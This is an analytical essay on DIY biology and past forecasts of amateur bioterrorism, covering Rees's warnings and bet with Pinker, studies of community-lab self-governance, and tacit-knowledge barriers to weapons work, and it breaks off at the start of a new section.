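# DIY biology, the fear of bioterrorism, and forecasts that AI will help amateurs cause harm

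## DIY biology and the fear of amateur bioterrorism

DIY (do-it-yourself) biology means doing biological experiments outside universities, research institutes and companies. Some practitioners are working scientists with side projects, and others are complete amateurs. They work in shared laboratories, garages and spare rooms, and occasionally experiment on their own bodies. The movement took its present form in the 2000s, as the cost of reading DNA fell steeply. Early on, people worried that someone with no employer or safety committee would engineer a dangerous pathogen and release it. Lalitha Sundaram, who works on biological risk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, later studied how community laboratories run and found more rules and more self-governance (checks that a community sets and enforces for itself) than those people had assumed. Forecasters now express much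 the same worry about amateurs who use AI.

### Who does biology outside institutions

*Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) traces amateur biology back to Charles Darwin and Gregor Mendel, and dates public attention to its modern form to the early 2000s. In 2003 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started iGEM, a genetic engineering competition for students, partly to show that people can design a biotechnology product without a doctorate. In 2005 Rob Carlson wrote in *Wired* about home genetic engineering and set up a laboratory in a garage. According to Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement*, he used it to continue projects begun at a research institute in Berkeley, so this pioneer of garage biology already had laboratory training.

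Around 2009 Mac Cowell and Jason Bobe started DIYbio.org, which gave scattered hobbyists a common meeting place, and the first community laboratories opened at about the same time. BioCurious in Silicon Valley raised $35,000 from the public to start, and Genspace opened in New York. Brookings, in an undated count, lists more than 50 spaces in the United States with nearly 30,000 people attached to them, about 60 groups in Europe and 22 in Asia. The American figure for people includes "enthusiasts" and "followers" as well as those who do experiments, so it is little help in estimating how many could carry out a difficult experiment.

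A community laboratory is a shared, member-run space where people practise DIY biology alongside other members, usually under house rules. Kuiken reports in *DIYbio* that Genspace also recruited an outside board in December 2011 to answer safety questions and review some projects. Other people work alone at home. Mehlman and colleagues note that some home experimenters publish what they do while others are secretive, and that American drug regulators might need a warrant to look inside a private house.

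Self-experimentation raises a different concern because it mainly endangers the person doing it, and the objections to it come from medical ethics. In 2017 Josiah Zayner, a prominent biohacker, injected himself on a livestream with gene-edited DNA meant to grow muscle. It didn't work. The term "biohacker" is used loosely, for Zayner as well as for members of a supervised evening class, and the law has responded to public stunts like his. The only American state law that Mehlman and colleagues found aimed specifically at DIY biology, passed in California in 2019, requires a warning label on gene therapy kits.

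Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or release from biological work, while biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology to cause harm. Training may fix a hobbyist's carelessness, but it would make a hobbyist who wants to cause an epidemic more dangerous. Commentators often confused the two problems. The Brookings commentary, for instance, moves within a few lines from the hobbyists' lack of safety training to the concern that terrorists could exploit the movement's openness.

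### Rees's forecasts

The most quoted warning came from the cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre where Sundaram works. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Rees (2001) wrote in *2001 : What Now?* that thousands of people, even millions, would "soon" have the technical capability to cause widespread epidemics. A single fanatic could cause one without a terrorist network, he wrote, and so could someone with the temperament of a computer-virus writer or someone "merely incompetent rather than malign".

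This forecast gives no date more specific than "soon," and it is vague about whom it covers. "Thousands" could mean professional scientists alone, but "millions" would have to include other people, which makes the forecast a warning about amateurs.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees predicted that "perhaps within a decade" some individuals would be able to trigger events on the scale of the worst terrorist outrages of the day, according to a passage reproduced by the bookseller eCampus. The prediction covered both biological and computer threats, and implied a date of about 2013. Times Higher Education, citing a magazine's account of a talk, reported Rees as saying that in 20 to 25 years ordinary individuals would hold power comparable with that of nuclear-armed states. If that second-hand report is right, the forecast period ends between about 2023 and 2028 and is not quite over. Both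 predictions concern what people would be able to do. The absence of an attack cannot on its own settle whether they were right, because people capable of an attack may not want to carry one out. Rees also put civilisation's chances of reaching 2100 at no better than even. *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, a review in The Independent, called the odds "eye-catching, but pretty much guesswork".

### The wager

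In 2002 Rees publicly bet $1,000 that there would be a biological catastrophe by 2020, according to The Independent. The prediction appeared on Long Bets, a website where people wager on matters of public importance. In 2017 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against it, with the winnings to go to charity.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an essay the two men wrote together, gives the terms of the bet. Rees bet that a single event, whether "bioterror or bioerror", would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident with the same effect as a terror attack. *Better Long* (Ostertag, 2020) quotes a clause saying that the casualty count should ideally include victims who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. Natural pandemics did not count.

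Covid-19 then emerged before the bet's deadline and far exceeded its threshold. Rees would win if the virus had escaped from a laboratory rather than jumped from an animal; otherwise Pinker would. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin and Pinker could have claimed the money, but both men thought the question too open and postponed settling.

In 2022, Rees and Pinker found a rule for settling their wager. As the science writer Matt Ridley described it in December 2024, Rees would win if, by the end of that year, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that a laboratory origin for COVID-19 was more likely than not. The rule came from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved to "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won.

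In *Betting men*, a letter written when the result of the bet was all but certain, Pinker (2024) acknowledged that winning would not settle the scientific question of the virus's origin, because a bet needs a fixed criterion. He told Ridley, who favours the laboratory explanation, that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, which meant he thought it somewhat more likely than not that his opponent in the bet had been right. Later assessments have not settled the question either. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence and still considered both explanations plausible. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, members of the World Health Organization's advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal source.

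None of this settles whether amateurs are dangerous, because the laboratory under suspicion was the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state institution staffed by trained scientists. If two agencies had concluded that the virus leaked from the laboratory, Rees would have won the bet because of an accident by professionals. Yet the reasons he gave on Long Bets, which Ridley quotes, were about "individual weirdos" and the thousands or millions of people who would be able to cause a disaster by 2020. People who cite the outcome for or against DIY biology tend to overlook that the bet's terms were much broader than his reasons for making it.

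### Calls for caution

Official bodies were more guarded. In May 2010, after the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell running on a synthetic genome, President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to look into the field. *New Directions* (2010), the commission's report, said that synthetic biology posed some unusual potential risks as "amateur" or "do-it-yourself" scientists took it up, and that government should identify and anticipate those risks. It added that people new to the field or outside institutions might not know the norms of safe conduct that professionals had developed.

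The Commission saw "no serious risk of completely novel organisms being constructed" outside institutions at that time, and no need for special limits on hobbyists. It did not predict an attack or set a date by which amateurs would become dangerous. It called for periodic reviews, the first within 18 months, with the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security taking part. If a review found serious unmanaged dangers, the Commission said, the government should consider compulsory oversight for all researchers, whoever funded their work. Its finding about novel organisms offered only limited reassurance, because an amateur who wanted to cause harm would not need one if an existing organism would suffice.

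Newspapers were less restrained. Kuiken collected headlines from about 2012, including "Amateurs Are New Fear in Creating Mutant Virus". Such headlines are hard to check as forecasts because they give no date. Kuiken thought much of the alarm was overblown, since critics overestimated what the hobbyists could do and underestimated their ethics.

Professionals did much of the research that prompted such fears. In 2011 two research groups, one Dutch and one American, made a dangerous virus spread more easily, and critics objected that it might escape or that terrorists might release it. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had synthesised an extinct virus. These researchers were trained and had institutional laboratories. Treating their results as evidence of a threat from amateurs assumes that amateurs will soon do what experts do today, and that assumption needs evidence of its own. State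 weapons programmes are even further from what amateurs can do. Rees and Pinker thought that governments, and terrorist groups with definite aims, would always hesitate to release something whose spread they could not predict.

By 2021 Rees described a slightly different attacker. The "real nightmare" in the joint essay is a deranged loner "with biotech expertise", someone with much more skill than the misfit or bungler of 2001. An expert acting alone is a threat that already exists inside institutions, and closing every community laboratory would not remove it.

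Academic lawyers and scientists were still warning about amateurs in the 2020s. Mehlman and colleagues argued in 2023 that newer gene-editing tools let people outside institutions do far more than before, and that infectious agents modified by such people could be a potent weapon if released deliberately. They did not estimate how likely such an attack was or when it might happen. They recommended only that the field largely continue to govern itself, and that its members have a duty to report rogue experiments.

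### Four claims inside the fear

Taken apart, the fear of the amateur bioterrorist contains four claims, and later evidence can bear on each of them separately.

1. Many amateurs would gain advanced laboratory skills.
2. Those skills would be enough to make a weapon.
3. Nobody would be watching.
4. Some of the people with the skills would intend harm.

Cheap equipment and published instructions let more people start doing biology, but a person who can alter a harmless microbe by following directions may still be far from able to make a weapon. Much of what such a person lacks is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that come from practice and are hard to pass on in writing.

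The third claim was doubtful even at the time. FBI agents raided basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion of dangerous chemicals, and from 2009 the bureau sent observers to the hobbyists' meetings. Bobe joked in 2010 that the DIYbio mailing list was 30% spammers and 70% law enforcement. Still, Mehlman and colleagues describe real gaps in oversight, because much American regulation applies to federally funded or commercial work, and a private person's work at home may be neither. Sending observers to public meetings also reveals little about people who never attend.

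The two sides differ less on the fourth claim than one might expect. Times Higher Education's *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an essay that closely follows Rees's book, says there will always be embittered loners and that one could be too many. Pinker did not deny that such people exist, but replied that very few people want senseless destruction and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen.

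The risk of bioterror depends on how many people are capable of it, which is the subject of the first two claims, even if the share who would do it stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million would release a pathogen if able to, and that being able to do it doesn't affect whether someone wants to. Among a million capable people, the chance that at least one is willing is about 63%. Among a thousand, it is about one in a thousand. This calculation excludes bioerror, which could come from anyone skilled enough to make something dangerous and careless enough to let it out by accident.

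Similar claims are now common about people who use AI. The dispute is over uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI compared with using other resources such as the internet. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes lone attacks with engineered viruses as very unlikely at present because of three technical barriers, and proposes signs that would indicate future AI systems were weakening those barriers. It treats state misuse as needing a separate analysis. In the 2000s, people argued that cheaper tools would produce dangerous amateurs, but they said little about who would teach them. An AI system that can coach a novice through laboratory work could fill that role, so the older forecasts are worth checking claim by claim before anyone reuses or rejects them.

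## Interviews, surveys and site studies of community laboratories

The third of the four claims, that nobody would be watching, is the easiest to check by talking to the people who run the laboratories. Lalitha Sundaram did this after some years of working in laboratories herself. According to European Forum Alpbach's *Lalitha Sundaram*, she had been a senior technician in Cambridge's pathology department and joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2017. Her doctorate was on how cells change when a parasite infects them, and she spent two years on a project to get a synthetic-biology test for arsenic past regulators and into use. She is now an assistant research professor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and at Cambridge's Centre for Pandemic Risk Management. The Centre for Science and Policy's *Dr Lalitha Sundaram* also lists a recent part-time secondment to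 the Foreign Office's arms control research unit and a seat on a government panel on responsible innovation in engineering biology.

Sundaram's main study of the hobbyists is *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), published in EMBO Reports. She first points out that people use "garage biotechnology", "bio-punk", "grinding" and even "transhumanism" for overlapping activities, though each term suggests something different about what is normal and legal. She then asks whether unregulated work is necessarily unsafe, and whether regulatory oversight necessarily makes it safer.

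Sundaram interviewed DIY biologists and examined how their laboratories organise themselves. She found that laboratories with little formal supervision had a good many rules of their own. She advised policymakers to treat DIY laboratories as a legitimate part of science and to pay attention to the norms their members already follow. It is harder to determine whether DIY laboratories are less safe than institutional ones, because that would require accident rates for both kinds of laboratory doing comparable work, which interviews cannot supply.

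### Laws, codes and house rules

*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023), a chapter in a book co-edited by Martin Rees, explains how these checks work together. It mentions the fear of "lone wolves" engineering pathogens, then argues that most DIY biology looks quite different.

Sundaram writes that every DIY laboratory falls under its country's biosafety and biosecurity rules, though the protection this gives varies by country. In *Rise of the biohackers*, published in Maclean's, the ethicist Daniel Munro explains that German law makes genetic engineering outside a licensed facility a crime, punishable by fines of €50,000 and up to three years in prison. London Biohackspace obtained a genetic modification licence from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The licence requires a safety panel, and the laboratory allows no pathogens, according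 to *Welcome to Gene Club* in BBC Science Focus. American law has the gaps that Mehlman and colleagues described, so safety there depends more on informal checks.

At workshops in Europe and the United States in 2011, DIY biologists drew up codes of ethics that committed them to transparency and peaceful purposes, among other things. The passage on safety read only "Safety: adopt safe practices", which is too vague to run a laboratory by. But Sundaram found that many laboratories make the code a condition of membership and add codes of practice with more specific instructions.

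BioCurious, the Silicon Valley laboratory, requires every member working at the bench to take a safety orientation, including people with degrees and laboratory experience, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper on myths about the field. A safety committee reviews requests to use any organism that is not on an approved list, and can change or reject an experiment's design. The house code that Mehlman and colleagues reproduce also requires members to declare in advance every reagent they bring in, and bans injecting substances, which would rule out a stunt like Zayner's. Most community laboratories restrict members to Biosafety Level 1, which covers work that poses no significant risk to health or the environment. One in Berkeley allows Level 2, which can involve moderate hazards.

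Sundaram gives most weight to habits that make members visible to one another. Some laboratories interview applicants, and some require people to work in pairs or groups, so that they have to explain their experiments to someone else while doing them. Members also help to manage the laboratory, which makes them more alert to safety and to the damage one bad incident would do to everyone's reputation. She concludes that they have a strong incentive to behave responsibly and "to be seen to be doing so".

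In 2020 several laboratory leaders and outside experts, including the president of the American Biological Safety Association, published the *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*. Its 250 pages cover chemical and equipment safety, along with matters a university manual would leave out, such as how to interview a prospective member or what to do about children at a festival stall. The growth from four words to 250 pages in nine years is decent evidence that the community took safety seriously. It is weaker evidence of how people usually behaved in the laboratories, because a handbook describes what people should do.

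### Sundaram's reply to the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Sundaram uses DIY biology as one case in a larger argument about the control of dangerous science. She argues mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in 2019. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful, but not catastrophic). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom argues that humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, and that someone will eventually draw one.

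Bostrom traces the danger to three current features of the world: little preventive policing, little global governance, and a wide variety of motives among the people and groups who might use a new technology. One way out would be far stronger surveillance and a global authority able to act decisively. According to Sundaram, Bostrom does not simply recommend this and concedes that it may be undesirable all things considered.

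She replies that leaving science alone and directing it from above are not the only options. Scientists' training, colleagues, employers and funders all influence what they are willing to do. She defines governance as everything by which technologies "are shaped and steered", including but not limited to regulation. She does not want to leave the matter to markets either, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction. She proposes an "almost federated" arrangement in which law, professional bodies, education and community norms all contribute to governance. She also warns that totalitarian governments have long justified surveillance as protection. DIY biology helps her case because it looks like the least likely place to find self-governance. If hobbyists with a "wild west" reputation have governed themselves, other fields probably can too.

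This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that weak law means no control, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument needs only a few people with destructive motives and a technology that lets them act on those motives. Norms work on people who want to belong, and expulsion from a hobby laboratory would hardly deter someone planning mass murder. The laboratories also do mostly low-hazard work, so their success with informal rules is little evidence of how well such rules would work against a black ball. Sundaram could respond that a surveillance state might miss the same people while doing great harm of its own. This may well be right, but it doesn't depend on anything she learned from DIY biologists.

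Her best-known historical example has a similar weakness. In the 1970s molecular biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), and in 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines, which later became the basis for much regulation. Sundaram also reports criticisms of the meeting. Only one bioethicist attended, and the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, so the scientists' self-governance covered accidents but not deliberate misuse.

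### Where DIY biologists work

Interviews show how a well-run laboratory operates, but not how many DIY biologists belong to one. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, tried to find out with the first survey of the movement. Its Synthetic Biology Project presented the results in *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* in November 2013. According to Vice, the researchers recruited 359 people through DIYbio.org and other message boards. Only 8% of them, about 29 people, worked exclusively at home. The Wilson Center concluded that the community was far more innocuous than news reports suggested.

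Munro repeated the finding as 92% working in shared spaces or community laboratories. That figure is easy to misread because many respondents used more than one kind of space. Someone who spends one evening a week at a community laboratory and the rest in a garage counts toward the 92%, but no safety committee reviews the work in the garage. The survey also missed anyone who avoids message boards, which presumably includes most people with something to hide. The surveyors also had ties to DIY biology. The lead author, Daniel Grushkin, had co-founded Genspace, and the Wilson Center had helped DIYbio.org draft its code of ethics. The 8% may be right for the people who answered, but it is a poor guide to how many people work alone.

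Later research studied fewer places in more depth. For *Short on time and big on ideas*, De Lange and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 managers and members at 11 community laboratories, half of the organisations they had identified worldwide as fitting their definition. That implies a total of about 22, while Brookings counted more than 50 spaces in the United States alone. The counts probably differ because of what each included. Researchers know the established laboratories fairly well but know much less about everyone else.

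### A test during the pandemic

Covid-19 was a harder test of self-governance, because thousands of strangers suddenly wanted to work on a dangerous virus. Many gathered on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform that three longtime DIY biologists had launched in 2019. Anyone could join and propose a project, and by late March 2020 its discussion space had nearly 2,000 registered users.

For *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023) searched public discussions on an open platform for DIY COVID-19 science. They looked for words related to biosafety in posts from March to August 2020, analysed about 1,300 pages of material, and then interviewed 31 people. Some early participants had talked about going out to collect samples, which could have brought the virus into their own laboratories, and others quickly objected.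 One interviewee said that an open platform risked welcoming "not necessarily evil doers, but incompetent doers".

JOGL's chief executive proposed a biosafety board on 11 March. By early April its ten members had published fifteen pages of guidelines, which included a ban on testing on humans or animals without prior approval. Wexler and colleagues call this the first global biosafety board in DIY biology, but its members thought it less remarkable and described it as the result of years of earlier work.

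The participants disagreed about how much power the board should have. Some wanted it to give advice when asked, and others wanted it to review projects whether or not their organisers agreed. In at least one case JOGL turned a project away for exceeding the board's ethical limits. But JOGL could only exclude people from its own platform, and a determined group could have carried on elsewhere. Board members and JOGL's leaders also doubted whether the guidelines had been of practical use to individual projects. Their doubts deserve some weight because they had the most reason to praise the guidelines.

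The study usefully draws on conversations from the time as well as later recollections. However, the researchers announced themselves, allowed users to opt out and read only public channels, and 19 of the 31 interviewees came from the biosafety group or the leadership. Wexler and colleagues established that an open community of amateurs and scientists could notice a hazard and organise a response within weeks. It is much less clear whether people then followed the advice at home.

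### Canada, Britain and Germany

Most early research concerned the United States. The sociologist Anna Verena Eireiner interviewed eight DIY biologists in Canada, eight in Germany and seven in Britain between May 2020 and September 2022. In *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) found that relations with the authorities varied a good deal. Canada's public health agency hosted national meetings of DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020, and many interviewees said they had made lasting contacts there. Britain's regulator kept more distance but offered a point of contact. In Germany the states oversee laboratories, and hobbyists could struggle to find out whom to ask.

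Canadians talked openly about their home laboratories, and one described having a working garage laboratory by 2010. People in Britain and Germany were more reserved, and some avoided the subject. Eireiner connects the Canadians' openness with permissive regulation and a North American fondness for garage start-ups. The German penalties may be another reason for silence, since people seldom tell an interviewer about something that could send them to prison. Munro had warned that such laws would drive people "into the shadows". If so, strict rules make home experiments harder to study, and perhaps also rarer.

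A companion paper, *Envisioning grassroots science* (Eireiner, 2025), added interviews with five regulators and a survey of 152 DIY biologists from around the world, conducted from March to November 2021. Of the respondents, 76% had a degree in the natural sciences or were studying for one. Much of the good practice that observers found may therefore have come from university training rather than from amateurs learning to govern themselves. A large influx of novices without that training might behave differently.

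Self-governance also takes time and money. Eireiner's interviewees in all three countries described scarce funds, overworked organisers and too little capacity to train people. British activity had declined since a peak around 2016 and 2017, and BricoBio in Montreal closed its physical space indefinitely in 2022. If a laboratory closes and a member takes the equipment home, the laboratory's rule about working in pairs no longer protects that member.

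### Lone workers and bad intent

Eireiner says that her recruitment probably favoured outgoing, well-connected people, and that those who work alone or at home may be under-represented. The same is likely to be true of most of this research, because people who agree to be studied by a sociologist are on average more comfortable about being observed than people who refuse, and a careless laboratory has good reason to decline an interview. The studies therefore support a fairly confident judgement about established community laboratories but only a very tentative one about DIY biology as a whole, since their methods are worst at reaching the people whom the original fear was mostly about.

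A second gap is that most of the measures the researchers documented are for biosafety and do little to stop a person who means harm. A few do bear on biosecurity. A screening interview may put off a suspicious applicant, a partner may notice an odd experiment, and KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported that laboratory directors monitor the materials going in and out. These checks make a community laboratory a bad place to prepare an attack in secret, but they cannot stop someone from going elsewhere. A patient person could also learn general skills in the laboratory without doing anything unusual.

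KQED reported on a workshop at the Center for Global Security Research. Participants judged that self-regulation was working well so far, but that an "unfortunate incident" would become more likely as the DIY biology community grew. One idea under discussion was a "soft" system of safety licences.

### Whether the warnings changed the outcome

Even if the community laboratories were as well run as Sundaram found, the people who raised the alarm were not necessarily mistaken, because their warnings may have helped to produce the good conduct. A forecast of harm can lead people to take precautions that prevent it, as when a warning about a dangerous bend makes drivers slow down.

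The order of events fits this idea, since the FBI was sending observers to hobbyists' meetings from 2009, two years before the codes of ethics. One organiser told BBC Science Focus that government agents at first made formal visits at least once a month, and informal ones perhaps more often. In 2012 the bureau held a joint meeting with DIY biologists on biosafety and paid for people to attend. Munro says the bureau encouraged the community to develop its codes, share knowledge and, if necessary, police itself. Outside funders paid for much of the other safety work. The Wilson Center funded an online service where hobbyists could ask biosafety experts questions. Wexler and colleagues report that a grant from Open Philanthropy, an American funder, paid for a three-day biosafety "boot camp" in 2019 and for work on best practices. Two of the people behind the boot camp later co-wrote the 2020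 handbook. The hobby probably would not have received all this attention if nobody had been worried about it.

Sundaram's account of motives supports the same conclusion. Practitioners want others to see them behaving responsibly because outsiders suspect them of being irresponsible, and that incentive would be weaker without the suspicion.

Outside influence may not fully explain DIY biologists' caution. Hobbyists have an obvious interest in not infecting themselves. London Biohackspace banned pathogens even though Britain's regulator was comparatively hands-off. The JOGL board formed within a few weeks because participants were alarmed by one another's proposals, although several of its members had learned biosafety in the earlier, outside-funded efforts. Settling the question would require studying DIY biologists whom nobody had warned, visited or funded. Such a group may not exist, because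 the movement shared its codes and advice internationally from early on.

The warnings and outreach most plausibly sped up and improved safety practices that many hobbyists were inclined to adopt anyway. The people who raised the alarm therefore deserve some credit for how laboratories behaved, but they deserve credit for preventing an attack only if some hobbyist would otherwise have been both willing and able to carry one out.

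## What amateurs achieved and what stood in their way

Whether a hobbyist could have carried out an attack depends on skill, and the best evidence of skill is what hobbyists have made. Much of it is modest. Mehlman and colleagues list glowing beer, made by putting a jellyfish gene into yeast, and frogs modified to grow larger. A dog breeder has been trying to correct a mutation that gives Dalmatians bladder stones. Other hobbyists have engineered bacteria that sense arsenic, and a Genspace project produced a cheap robot for routine laboratory work. The Open Insulin Project, which began in a Californian community laboratory in 2015, set out to make insulin for $7 a vial, compared with $175 to $300 for the commercial product. In 2019 some biohackers claimed to have copied one of the world's most expensive gene therapies. Lists of DIY biology's achievements tend to mix finished work with aims,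 such as the insulin, and claims, such as the gene therapy.

Some genetic engineering has become easy. A *New Yorker* writer who had done no hands-on laboratory work since high school bought a kit, followed the instructions and changed one letter of a bacterium's genome in a weekend. But someone else had chosen the experiment and supplied the DNA, so the result is very little evidence of what a beginner could do without a kit.

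Catherine Jefferson, Filippa Lentzos and Claire Marris, social scientists at King's College London, wrote in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) that people doing the more sophisticated DIY experiments tended to be trained biologists. This fits the high share of science graduates in Eireiner's later survey. The geneticist George Church thought heritable gene editing in humans was probably feasible in a biohacker space, but he was talking about someone who already had molecular biology skills.

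Complete amateurs often got stuck much earlier. A London group struggled with pipetting, the transfer of tiny measured volumes of liquid. A Manchester group found it the hardest part of a routine test, and its more experienced members said the technique had taken them weeks to learn. Students had similar trouble even with professors to guide them. A researcher who followed two teams in the iGEM competition described repeated failed experiments, and a student on another team gave up laboratory work after a few weeks because there was no time to learn the basics. These anecdotes date from the movement's early years and do not establish how often amateurs failed.

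### Stunts, raids and illegal laboratories

Nobody has publicly traced an outbreak to a DIY biologist. Small accidents could have gone unreported, since a hobbyist who fell ill at home might never tell anyone why.

The biohackers' stunts involved no attempt to spread disease. A year after Zayner's livestream, another man injected himself on camera with a treatment for genital herpes. A more recent case, like the basement raids of 2004 and 2008, apparently concerned chemicals. *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* (Silva, 2026) reported that hazardous-materials crews had gone for the second time that year to the home of an 18-year-old science graduate doing independent cancer research. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If that is right, the case involved no pathogens and no intent to harm. The researcher, as a science graduate,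 was also hardly a novice.

The laboratory that most resembled the public's fears belonged to a business. In late 2022 a garden hose led a code-enforcement officer to an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California, where federal investigators later reported at least 20 infectious agents, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The company behind it was trying to make money by importing faulty Covid tests and selling them under false descriptions. It had hired phone salespeople, supermarket workers and others with no relevant experience. In 2026 a jury convicted its founder, Jia Bei Zhu, on 12 counts, mostly of fraud. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, three federal agencies had concluded that the pathogens were part of a failed attempt to manufacture tests and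 posed no risk to humans. Local officials have been less satisfied with the federal work and, according to Rep. Costa's office, say that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent two days at the site and did not test the materials. Zhu has asked for a new trial, and the court has scheduled sentencing for 14 December 2026.

On 31 January 2026 police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house linked to Zhu and found a suspected laboratory in the garage. The findings so far give little support to people who have cited the case as proof that amateurs can now set up home laboratories. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of the items were consistent with parts for diagnostic tests. The FBI also found some older influenza samples, which sequencing showed were neither new nor engineered, and saw no sign of a continuing threat to the public. Investigators thought the materials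 might be left over from Reedley, or from a medical laboratory that Zhu had planned to open in Las Vegas. TribLive's *1 person is arrested after a suspected biolab found at Las Vegas* reports that Zhu's lawyer denied his client was involved in a laboratory at the house and pointed out that Zhu had been in custody for three years.

Howell was more worried in *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (2026), stressing Zhu's links to the Chinese Communist Party and reports that visitors to the garage had fallen ill. The reassurance is also provisional, because the FBI's laboratory had tested 15 of 1,266 samples, with more testing to follow, according to slides from a Nevada counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC, *Chinese Biolab Investigation*, 2026).

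Based on the evidence so far, the garage was used as storage for a failed business. No hobbyist seems to have worked there, and nobody has shown that anyone planned an attack. The case is more troubling as evidence about oversight. SNCTC says the materials arrived at the house in late 2023, so they sat for about two years in a home that the owner rented to short-term guests.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge and five "myths"

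The usual explanation for the amateurs' modest results is tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Jefferson and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguish three kinds:

- *Weak* tacit knowledge is what someone could write down but hasn't, such as a small correction that everyone in one laboratory makes and nobody has published.
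- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as pipetting, which people learn by doing it.
- *Communal* tacit knowledge arises when specialists from different fields work together, so that no single member has all of it.

A better manual could supply weak tacit knowledge, and patient practice might supply the somatic kind, but someone working alone has no obvious way to get the communal kind.

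Jefferson and colleagues used this idea to challenge five common assumptions, which they called myths:

1. Synthetic biology is making biology easy enough for terrorists to exploit.
2. The DIY biology community could give terrorists knowledge, tools and equipment.
3. Cheaper made-to-order DNA makes it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
4. Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
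5. Terrorists want biological weapons that cause mass casualties.

Skeptics of the threat replied that professionals were themselves still struggling to make standard biological parts work. Better engineering doesn't make a technology accessible to everyone either. Airliners consist of well-understood parts, but an ordinary member of the public can't build one. They thought that people who linked hobbyists to terrorism had overrated the work in community laboratories. Even with cheap DNA, making a working organism is difficult. The researcher Kathleen Vogel interviewed the team behind a celebrated virus experiment and found that one crucial step depended on a craft skill, though the published method didn't indicate the difficulty. In the two experiments on new pathogens that critics cite most often, the scientists had not designed the dangerous result.

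To assess the risk of mass casualties, they looked at history and counted three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people. In 1984 a cult in Oregon made restaurant customers ill to keep them from voting. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made repeated attempts between 1990 and 1995, but its biological attacks caused no disease, even though it had a well-equipped laboratory and a large scientific library. Letters posted in 2001 infected at least 22 people and killed five. None of the three was the work of DIY biologists. In 2008 an American commission judged it more likely than not that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and thought they could get a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. No biological attack on that scale followed.

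Jefferson and colleagues said that by "myth" they did not mean "falsehood", and they accepted that a small attack was possible. Their evidence came from years of attending meetings, from documents and from a one-day workshop, so they had not tested what untrained people can do. They conceded that scholars like themselves tend to emphasise the social complexity of science because it makes their own expertise look necessary. They also saw a deeper problem, which was that synthetic biologists were trying to make craft skill unnecessary. The more synthetic biologists succeed, the less protection a lack of craft skill provides.

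### Evidence from weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet biological weapons scientists, along with technicians and managers. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s and staffed with leading virologists. They needed about five years to acquire the expertise for weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists from another facility trained them. Veterans of the American programme, which had no such teachers, told her that about two decades passed before they felt they knew enough.

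She also found that people who had mastered one agent had to relearn a good deal to work with another, so a group that failed and switched agents largely had to start over. These problems arose even in programmes with money, laboratories and access to the scientific literature, which is why she emphasises experience and the organisation that lets specialists learn from one another.

In one interview, she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he finished by admitting that it wasn't so simple. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. An expert's first impression may therefore be a poor guide to how hard the work would be for a novice, and many of the early warnings about amateurs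 came from experts.

This evidence is limited because states wanted weapons an army could rely on, while someone who only wants to hurt people can tolerate many failures. The Aum cult did not need military reliability and still failed, which partly answers this objection, but it is one group, working in the early 1990s.

### The case that routine skill is enough

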